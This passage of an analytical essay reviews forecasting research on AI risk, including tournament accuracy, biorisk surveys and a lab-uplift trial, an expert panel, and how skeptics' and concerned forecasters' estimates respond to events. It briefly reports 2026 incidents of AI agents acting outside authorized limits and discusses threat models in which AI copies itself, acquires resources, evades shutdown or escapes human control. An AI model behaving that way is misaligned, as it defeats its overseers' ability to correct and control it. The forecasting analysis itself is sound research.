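Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts' error was larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million. Expecting new technology to arrive slowly, which had made forecasts about AI less accurate, made forecasts about hydrogen more accurate.

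Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. Individual forecasters did far better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

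The institute also sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and found that the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. A good or bad short-run record, including the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad result, is therefore not a reason to accept or dismiss a low estimate of long-run risk. However, the accuracy scores combine forecasts about AI with forecasts about energy and weapons, so accuracy on AI alone could still be linked to beliefs about AI risk.

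More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The tournament's results don't show whether people change their risk estimates when the evidence changes. A study of biological risk came closer to showing this, because its participants said in advance how they would react to particular advances in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It published the results in July 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

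The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. When the experts assumed that AI systems had gained certain abilities, the median rose to 1.5%. One of these abilities was matching a top-performing team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

AI systems reached that score much sooner than the forecasters had expected. Experts who had said they would raise their estimate fivefold should then have done so, unless they had learned something reassuring in the meantime. The institute does not appear to have published a follow-up with the same 68 people.

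A later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, gives a rough idea of what happened. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. By the time of the survey, leading AI models were outscoring expert virologists on the troubleshooting test. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts gave before assuming any new AI abilities.

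If conditional forecasts were a good guide, the answer should have been nearer 1.5%. The later question was even slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but caused at least $1 trillion of damage. But the second sample had a larger share of superforecasters, and it's unclear how many people took part in both surveys. Some respondents may not have known about the test result. Others may have thought a written test was a poor measure of what AI could help someone do.

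The second survey was part of a study that offered evidence for this last view. The nonprofit Active Site was running a randomized trial to test whether AI models help novices do practical laboratory work. The 153 participants had eight weeks to complete tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025, several of which lacked their usual biological safeguards.

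The forecasters expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI helps somewhat, but it didn't support the large effect most forecasters had predicted.

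Superforecasters were closest, with median predictions of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. Superforecasters overestimated AI's practical help by less than experts did, although they had underestimated its test scores by more. That fits the skeptical claim that high test scores take a long time to turn into effects in the world. But this is only one trial, and the models the novices used are now more than a year old.

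Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. By then they knew the trial's results and had seen one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Parry and colleagues also asked how a future trial with newer models would change these estimates. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, the median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, the median forecast would rise to 1.3%.

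The forecasters had expected about 27% of the group with AI to succeed, but only about 5% did. Their answers about future trials implied that a difference of that size should slightly more than halve their estimate of the risk. Their median estimate fell by a third, a somewhat smaller drop, and nearly half of them did not change their estimates at all. This comparison is crude, because the answers about future trials concerned newer models and the forecasters had also seen one another's numbers.

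This is the best available evidence that forecasters respond to news about AI roughly as they say they will. But the news was reassuring, and the outcome was far less extreme than an existential catastrophe, so the finding doesn't show whether a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would raise it to 1% after bad news.

### The expert panel in 2026

Since 2025 the institute has also run a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The experts include computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the first survey, and so recorded how the same people's views had changed over about nine months.

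Panelists predicted how much AI will affect society by 2040 using the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Credit cards, a technology of the decade, are at level 7. Electricity, a technology of the century, is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 points to 0.17. In 2025 the most common view among superforecasters was that AI would be a technology of the decade, and by 2026 it was that AI would be a technology of the century. However, about three-quarters of the panelists stayed within one point of their first answer. Among all panelists,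 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point.

A technology can rank higher on this scale without being more dangerous. The superforecasters had come to think that AI would matter more, but about 70% of them still expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

The panel's new question about AGI concerned AI that can outperform about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Despite its title, the post doesn't compare these dates with earlier ones.

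In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an advanced AI system in 2060, fourteen years later than the experts did. In 2026, superforecasters expected AGI no later than the experts did. The definitions and participants differed between the two years, so this doesn't prove that superforecasters had come to expect advanced AI sooner.

Superforecasters also expected faster progress on software tasks than experts did. METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete at a given success rate, based on how long those tasks take humans. The median superforecaster expected a model to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups thought the best model at the end of 2026 would manage about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with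 more than seven months left for another model to pass the forecast.

The institute had already noted the same pattern after an earlier survey. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that progress on benchmarks was exceeding most forecasters' near-term expectations.

Estimates of catastrophe are harder to follow over time, because the institute hasn't reported the same people's answers to the same question at two dates. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI will cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked people to suppose either that AI would still be merely a capable assistant in 2030, or that it would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median answers were:

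| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, without assuming anything about the speed of progress. The 2026 experts gave a lower chance even when they assumed rapid progress. Because the 2026 experts are a different and broader group, the comparison can't show that anyone became less worried. But it is a reason to doubt that three years of surprising progress have made experts in general much more worried.

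A big change in expected AI progress also needn't change a risk estimate much. Take an expert who accepts the table's figures of 2% and 10% for 2100, and suppose for simplicity that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities. If this expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the overall risk is

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% = 3.6%.

Doubling the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40% raises the overall risk to 5.2%, an increase of less than half. Even if rapid progress were certain, the risk would rise only to 10%. The 20% and 40% are invented for illustration. Someone who thinks the risk is low even with very capable AI can become much more confident that progress will be rapid and still give a low estimate.

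Panelists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous, because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would become large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't refute that argument, which is about control.

The institute reported its next survey in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. That survey was about benefits such as longer lives, so it does not show how estimates of catastrophe have changed.

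### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

The cruxes from the 2023 collaboration were meant to be a more direct test, but most of them run until 2030, and the institute does not appear to have ruled on any. The table shows an informal reading of eight of them as of early October 2026, based on the wording in Rosenberg and colleagues. "Not met" means not met yet.

| Event | Status | What matters for the ruling |
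|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Not met, as far as is known | One group must find all three abilities |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power | Disputed | Whether pausing or containing a system is enough |
| AI is responsible for solving one of a list of famous open mathematics problems | Unsettled | A panel must credit the AI with the key steps |
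| Yearly corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | Not met | Investment has grown |
| The computing power needed for the best result on a leading benchmark falls 100-fold within a month | Not met, as far as is known | Gradual gains don't count |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | Not met | Voluntary testing doesn't count |
| Enforced international agreements pause AI research for six months | Not met | Pauses by single companies don't count |
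| The tournament's superforecasters put AI extinction risk at 5% or more | Cannot be met before 2030 | The institute must survey them again that year |

The shutdown question is the hardest to judge. It covers systems that cost at least $10 million to develop, and its list of power-seeking behavior includes autonomous hacking and attempts to get around a developer's restrictions. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents acted outside their authorized limits, and some companies paused work in response. A case for "yes" is that the companies tried to stop such systems after this kind of behavior. But a company that pauses training or tightens its controls, and then carries on, arguably has not tried to disable or destroy anything, which would make the answer "no".

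Concerned participants gave this event a 30% chance by 2030 and skeptics gave it 5%, so its occurrence would support the concerned group's forecast. But it would do little to persuade the skeptics, whose median estimate of existential catastrophe if the event happened was only 0.2%.

The evaluator crux is met only if METR or a similar group concludes that the most advanced models have all three abilities, either in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it. An alarming incident isn't enough. A demonstration of skillful hacking, for example, wouldn't show whether a model could pay for its own computers and keep running despite attempts to remove it. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete don't show that either.

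The mathematics question requires a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers must also agree that the key pieces came from prompts to an AI system, so a company's announcement of a proof can't settle the question. Skeptics thought this outcome more likely than concerned participants did, at 20% against 10%. If the panel rules that AI has solved one of these problems, that will be impressive evidence of AI's capability, but it won't show that skeptics underestimated AI more than concerned participants did.

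Concerned participants gave mandatory testing an 80% chance by 2030, while skeptics gave it 10%. The skeptics' forecast looks better so far, but more than three years remain. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but restricting who can use a model is different from requiring tests before its release.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. It decided that the June directive did not count because the models had already been released. If it reads the 2023 questions as literally, some events that look like obvious confirmations may not qualify.

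Most of these rulings would hardly affect the skeptics' estimates. Only two of the eight events, the evaluator's finding and the change of mind among superforecasters, would raise the median skeptic's estimate to 1%. The first has apparently not happened, and the second can't happen yet. Skeptics who have kept low estimates through 2026 have therefore not clearly broken the commitments they made in 2023, when they said that many of the events that have since made headlines would not change their minds much.

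### The test that nobody has run

No one appears to have published a follow-up with the 22 participants in the 2023 collaboration. Some may belong to the institute's current panel, but its published results don't identify them. So it isn't known whether the skeptics still put the risk near 0.1% or the concerned participants have moved from 20%.

Nobody has run the project's central test, which is whether people change their estimates as they said they would. Participants recorded their conditional forecasts in spring 2023, before almost all of the evidence described here. The institute could now ask each participant which events they think have happened and how high they now think the risk is, then compare the answers with those forecasts. It could do this before 2030 because it would need the participants' own views of the events rather than a final ruling on whether they happened.

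The concerned group needs to be tested as much as the skeptics do. In 2023, policy news changed some members' views more than the group had predicted, and later events could have done the same, in either direction.

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that even if one side turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030, it will still be unclear how far to trust that side about 2100. The tournament's results so far give little reason to trust that side much more, since the best near-term forecasters did not agree with one another about the long run.

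## A few shared beliefs or many separate ones

If skeptics' estimates are low because of a few shared beliefs rather than many separate ones, accepting one of the other side's premises should close most of the gap between the two sides. The answers Rosenberg and colleagues collected in 2023 allow a rough test of this.

### Accepting one of the other side's premises

One question was whether world output will, in some year up to 2070, exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%. The highest estimate from a skeptic, 11%, was below the lowest from a concerned participant, 15%. Another question was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median was 25% among concerned participants and 1% among skeptics.

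The table compares the groups' starting medians with their estimates assuming each event happens. The last three rows give estimates for different outcomes instead of adding an assumption, so they don't show anyone updating. The last two columns are new calculations from the group medians. The final column uses logarithms so that halving the ratio counts the same whatever its starting value. For growth, the calculation is 1 − ln 52 ÷ ln 250, or 28%.

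| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 25% | 0.1% | 250 | |
| The same, assuming 15% growth by 2070 | 26% | 0.5% | 52 | 28% |
| The same, assuming the evaluator's finding by 2030 | 25% | 1% | 25 | 42% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 37% |
| Any of six bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 72% |
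| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 95% |

Neither assumption changes the gap between the two groups much. It is 24.9 percentage points to start with, 25.5 assuming explosive growth, and 24 assuming the evaluator's finding.

The 42% figure also depends on which version of the question and which reported medians are used. In the ten-minute version of the evaluator question, the conditional medians were 20% and 0.25%, which would close only 21% of the gap. For the longer version, the study's table lists medians of 25% and 1%, but an appendix lists 30.5% and 0.25%, which would close 13%.

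Assuming that an event will certainly happen concedes more than the concerned participants themselves believe. Suppose instead that the median skeptic adopted their 25% chance of the evaluator's finding, and kept the skeptics' views about what it would mean. The new estimate would be

0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1% ≈ 0.33%.

Adopting their 43% for explosive growth gives about 0.27%. Different expectations about either event therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement.

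The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%, although outsiders often assume that skeptics doubt it will arrive. "Powerful" meant better than people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If every AI catastrophe requires such a system, assuming that one will exist only raises an estimate of 0.1% to 0.11%. But the definition leaves out physical abilities, which skeptics expected to take longer, and some of them thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people.

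Individual skeptics' comments help explain why so much disagreement remains. James argued that an AI might only just pass the evaluator's test, and that passing wouldn't mean it could improve itself or was harming anyone. James also argued that people would respond by working harder on safeguards. Flint saw no link between economic growth and extinction, and thought extinction would come from serious misalignment. When either skeptic gives up one reason for a low estimate, another replaces it, as one would expect if the reasons are separate.

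Kim, by contrast, started at 0.02% and would go to 5%, a 250-fold increase, on the single discovery that the evaluator reported all three abilities, because an AI that spread like a virus could hide and work towards its own goal for decades. The two hypotheses may each be right about different skeptics.

The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises conceded more than anyone in the 2023 study. Even assuming the first four premises, which end with a trillion dollars of damage, the product of their medians for the last two is 2%, compared with 38% for Carlsmith. Carlsmith's estimate goes from 25 times theirs to 19 times theirs when the first four premises are assumed, so assuming them closes less than a tenth of the gap on a log scale.

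Most of what remains is their confidence in human control. The forecasters may have had several reasons for this confidence, even though it looks like a single shared premise. One might expect early AI systems to be too weak to take over, while another might expect governments to act after the first disaster.

### Changing the outcome instead

The gap between the estimates of skeptics and those of people more concerned about AI risk narrows by only 37% when the question changes from extinction to a catastrophe that could leave two-fifths of humanity alive. It should nearly vanish if skeptics gave low estimates mainly because the last survivors are hard to kill.

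The six bad outcomes close much more of the gap, but for a reason that has little to do with extinction. Three of the outcomes are extinction through human misuse of AI, extinction that an AI intends, and extinction by accident. The fourth is the loss of half the population. The other two are miserable worlds, one that people create by misusing AI and one in which AI makes life miserable without anyone directing it to. A world counts as miserable if people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The actual median in 2020–2022 was Bolivia's 5.7.

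Skeptics thought both miserable worlds were more likely than concerned participants did (4% versus 2%, and 2.5% versus 1%). For extinction that an AI intends, the concerned participants' median was 12% and the skeptics' was about 0.02%. The combined estimates are fairly close partly because each group worries about something the other thinks less likely.

Some people with high estimates also separate extinction from other disasters. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post about the study had estimates that otherwise resembled the concerned group's, but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes. The reader also thought the focus on extinction might mislead people.

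The thousand-year figures are better evidence that the skeptics share a belief in slow change. The concerned participants put most of their 40% before 2100. The skeptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century, and 20% for the eight centuries after that. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected it in 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen.

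These answers don't show that skeptics expect extinction later, because the long-run question combined extinction with misery. The year 2450 is also hard to interpret because, as the LessWrong commenter pointed out, the displacement question doesn't make clear whether AI has displaced humans if people willingly follow AI advisers that serve them well, or slowly turn into artificial minds themselves.

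In the survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk tripled when the forecast period was a century longer. This effect is large but far smaller than the gap between the camps.

### How much of the risk depends on one event

A skeptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance must imagine some futures in which it happens. If one premise keeps the estimate low, most of those futures should be ones in which that premise turns out to be false. The share of the risk that runs through an event C is

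P(C) × P(U|C) ÷ P(U),

where U is existential catastrophe by 2100. For explosive growth, the skeptics' medians give

0.02 × 0.5% ÷ 0.1% = 10%.

For the evaluator's finding, the same calculation is 0.01 × 1% ÷ 0.1%, which is also 10%. About 90% of the median skeptic's risk therefore comes from futures without explosive growth by 2070, and about 90% comes from futures where no evaluator reports those abilities by 2030. By contrast, for the imaginary skeptic who gave a common factor a 0.14% chance, about 90% of the risk comes from futures where that factor is present.

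So neither event would by itself give the typical skeptic a high estimate, though either could be an early sign of something that would. An evaluator might find nothing in 2030 even if AI escapes human control in 2085, so a small share is only weak evidence against a premise about the whole century.

A large share of the risk can also mislead. Nearly all of a skeptic's risk presumably comes from scenarios where powerful AI exists, but skeptics already expect powerful AI, so doubts about it can't explain their low estimates. An event's share is informative only when compared with the event's own probability. An event with a 10% chance and no bearing on the risk would still account for 10% of it by coincidence. Explosive growth accounts for 10% of the risk although the median skeptic gives it only a 2% chance, so growth does matter to that skeptic's estimate.

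These figures are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people. Another question was whether, by 2030, a panel of top superforecasters will be at least 90% sure that some technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100. For that question, the same calculation on the skeptics' medians gives a share of 150%, which one person's forecasts could not produce if they were coherent.

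Calculations for individual skeptics avoid that problem and show differences that a group median hides. The evaluator's finding accounts for 35% of Gus's risk, although Gus gives it only a 3.5% chance, and for 25% of Kim's, although Kim gives it 0.1%. It hardly matters to Blake's or Flint's estimate, because its share of their risk is close to the chance they give it. For Blake the share is about 17% and the chance is 15%, and for Flint both are about 1%.

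### The same reasons in different studies

Skeptics in different studies give similar reasons for their views. The table covers five groups: two that forecast the risk directly, one that assessed Carlsmith's premises, and two samples of AI researchers.

| Study | Change will be slow | People will keep control | AI won't have dangerous goals | Killing everyone is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps the most common argument |
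| Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises | Little sign: 80% for capable systems by 2070 | Yes, most of the gap with Carlsmith | No separate question | Outcome didn't require it |
| 2023 collaboration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gates's interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes, because designers would prevent them | Not a common objection |
| Field's survey | 42% said AGI is too far away to worry about | 35% said we can always turn AIs off | 37% said AIs will be tools without goals | No question |

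Of the four beliefs, only confidence in human control appears in every row, which makes it the strongest candidate for a shared premise. But a belief can be common without determining anyone's estimate.

The five rows also come from fewer than five independent samples. The 2023 skeptics had all taken part in the tournament. Field took his statements from Gates's interviews, and both recruited mainly from authors at the same kind of conference. Some of the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises may also have been in the tournament. The evidence comes mostly from two populations, superforecasters and machine learning researchers.

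Skeptics who give the same reasons still disagree about what would change their minds. If they assumed explosive growth, five of the eleven skeptics from 2023 would raise their estimates of catastrophe, two would lower them, and four would keep them the same. Ash would go from 0.1% to 0.5%. Dean, who thought explosive growth more likely than any other skeptic did, would go from 1% to 0.7%.

The concerned participants were just as divided, with six lowering their estimates and five raising them. Vincent put the risk at 60% with explosive growth and about 14% without it, reasoning that AI that can transform an economy probably has much in common with AI that can destroy the world. Stella put it at 1% with explosive growth and about 20% without it. The question counted only production under human control, so Stella reasoned that such growth would mean people had learned to control very capable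 AI.

Across all 22 participants, forecasts of explosive growth correlated at 0.72 with estimates of existential catastrophe. This is weaker support for a shared premise about growth than it appears, because the organizers had recruited one group with high risk estimates and one with low estimates. Any belief on which the groups differed would therefore correlate with risk estimates. To show that growth forecasts matter, the correlation would have to hold within each group. Stella thought explosive growth was more likely than Vincent did, but their answers imply overall risks of about 10% for Stella and 30% for Vincent.

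The shared premise may be a general view of evidence and change rather than a belief about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants trusted such arguments more and often started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Answers to one question show this difference. If experts agreed by 2030 on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.1%.

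A general distrust of theory could keep estimates low regardless of the particular argument, and questions about AI in 2030 would not reveal it. But readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two objections to calling this a difference in worldview. One pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned participants also rely on theory when they think about other subjects. If they do so only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who expects things to continue, whatever kind of argument they prefer. The institute's questions for future research include whether the same difference appears in other debates.

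### How many independent judgments

The eleven skeptics had spent months in the same tournament, and nine belonged to the small community of superforecasters. They may have learned from one another, which would make their low estimates weaker evidence than if they had reached them separately.

The skeptics' answers suggest that they pay attention to what superforecasters think. Their highest-ranked question was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI. The next was the question about lethal technology, which also depends on superforecasters' views. Based on the skeptics' median estimates, half of the risk they see comes from scenarios in which superforecasters do become more worried.

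Rosenberg and colleagues think the skeptics would probably take the change of mind as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, rather than defer to their peers. The numbers give this reading some support, since the median skeptic would raise their estimate only to 1% if the median superforecaster's rose to 5% or more.

The concerned group has the same problem, since the organizers recruited it largely through one network, whose members probably read many of the same authors. The group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will say they have halved their own estimates of existential catastrophe. If they do, the median concerned participant would cut their estimate by much more than half, from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all. Gus explained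 that these researchers seem to think very differently, so if they aren't convincing now, a change in their views might not be convincing either.

Shared influences can greatly reduce the value of a large group. If the errors of every pair of forecasters have the same correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts is only as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For eleven people and a correlation of 0.2, that is 3.7 independent forecasters. For a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.8. These correlations are only illustrations, since nobody can measure errors in forecasts about 2100 yet. The huge spread of the skeptics' estimates doesn't prove independence either, because a mistake they all shared would shift every estimate without narrowing the spread.

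Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how much the skeptics' steadiness proves. One, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament, argued that when careful people spend many hours on a long argument and still find it weak, its supporters should trust it less. This reader also thought the two sides faced unequal pressures, because superforecasters would lose little by moving to 2% or 3%, whereas people in AI safety may have come to see their work as some of the most important in history.

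A participant in the 2023 study replied that the organizers had picked these superforecasters because their estimates were low, so failing to persuade them is very different evidence from failing to persuade superforecasters chosen at random. The first reader answered that the tournament hadn't selected its superforecasters for skepticism, and that those superforecasters had barely changed their estimates either. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics took a middle position, saying that the result still carried some information because many hours of debate could have exposed flaws in the skeptics' early thinking but didn't.

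That middle position seems right. The skeptics' initial agreement is not evidence about AI, because the organizers arranged it. Their failure to change their views is some evidence that the case for concern is weaker than its supporters think. But the 2023 skeptics were a subset of the tournament's participants, so the two studies' results are not fully independent evidence. The concerned participants' failure to change their views much is likewise some evidence against the skeptics' case, though the study tested these participants less thoroughly.

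### Two surprises at once

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants about one event at a time. They expected the answers to be connected, since AI is more likely to be able to write and deploy better AI by itself in a world where METR finds evidence of power-seeking. But they say they don't know how participants would react to a combination of events.

This omission matters more than any other for choosing between the two hypotheses. A skeptic whose answers match the medians would put the risk at 0.1% overall, 0.5% assuming explosive growth, and 1% assuming the evaluator's finding. Even if this skeptic thinks the two events are independent of each other, these answers don't determine what risk the skeptic would estimate if *both* happened.

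If the two events bear on separate reasons for the low estimate, each should multiply the estimate by the same factor as it would alone. Growth multiplies it by five and the finding by ten, so together they would raise it to 5%. If the skeptic would learn much the same thing from either event, the second would add little to the first, and the estimate would stay near 1%.

The estimate could also be much higher. The chance of the finding *and* a catastrophe is 0.01 × 1%, or 0.01%. The chance of both events and a catastrophe can't be more than that. Since the chance of both events is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02%, the skeptic's estimate if both happen could consistently be as high as

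0.01% ÷ 0.02% = 50%.

If this skeptic put the chance of catastrophe at 50% in a world with both explosive growth and AI that evades shutdown, their low overall estimate would depend almost entirely on the belief that such a world is very unlikely. At 1%, they would expect humanity to survive even in that world, and a critic would have to argue against some other belief.

The maximum depends on how closely the skeptic thinks the two events are connected. If the skeptic thinks explosive growth has a 50% chance of following the evaluator's finding, the chance of both rises to 0.5% and the highest consistent estimate falls to 2%. Researchers would therefore also need to ask how likely each pair of events is to happen together, and how likely catastrophe would be if they did. The study's 37 questions make 666 pairs, far too many to ask about, but growth and the evaluator's finding would be a good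 pair to start with.
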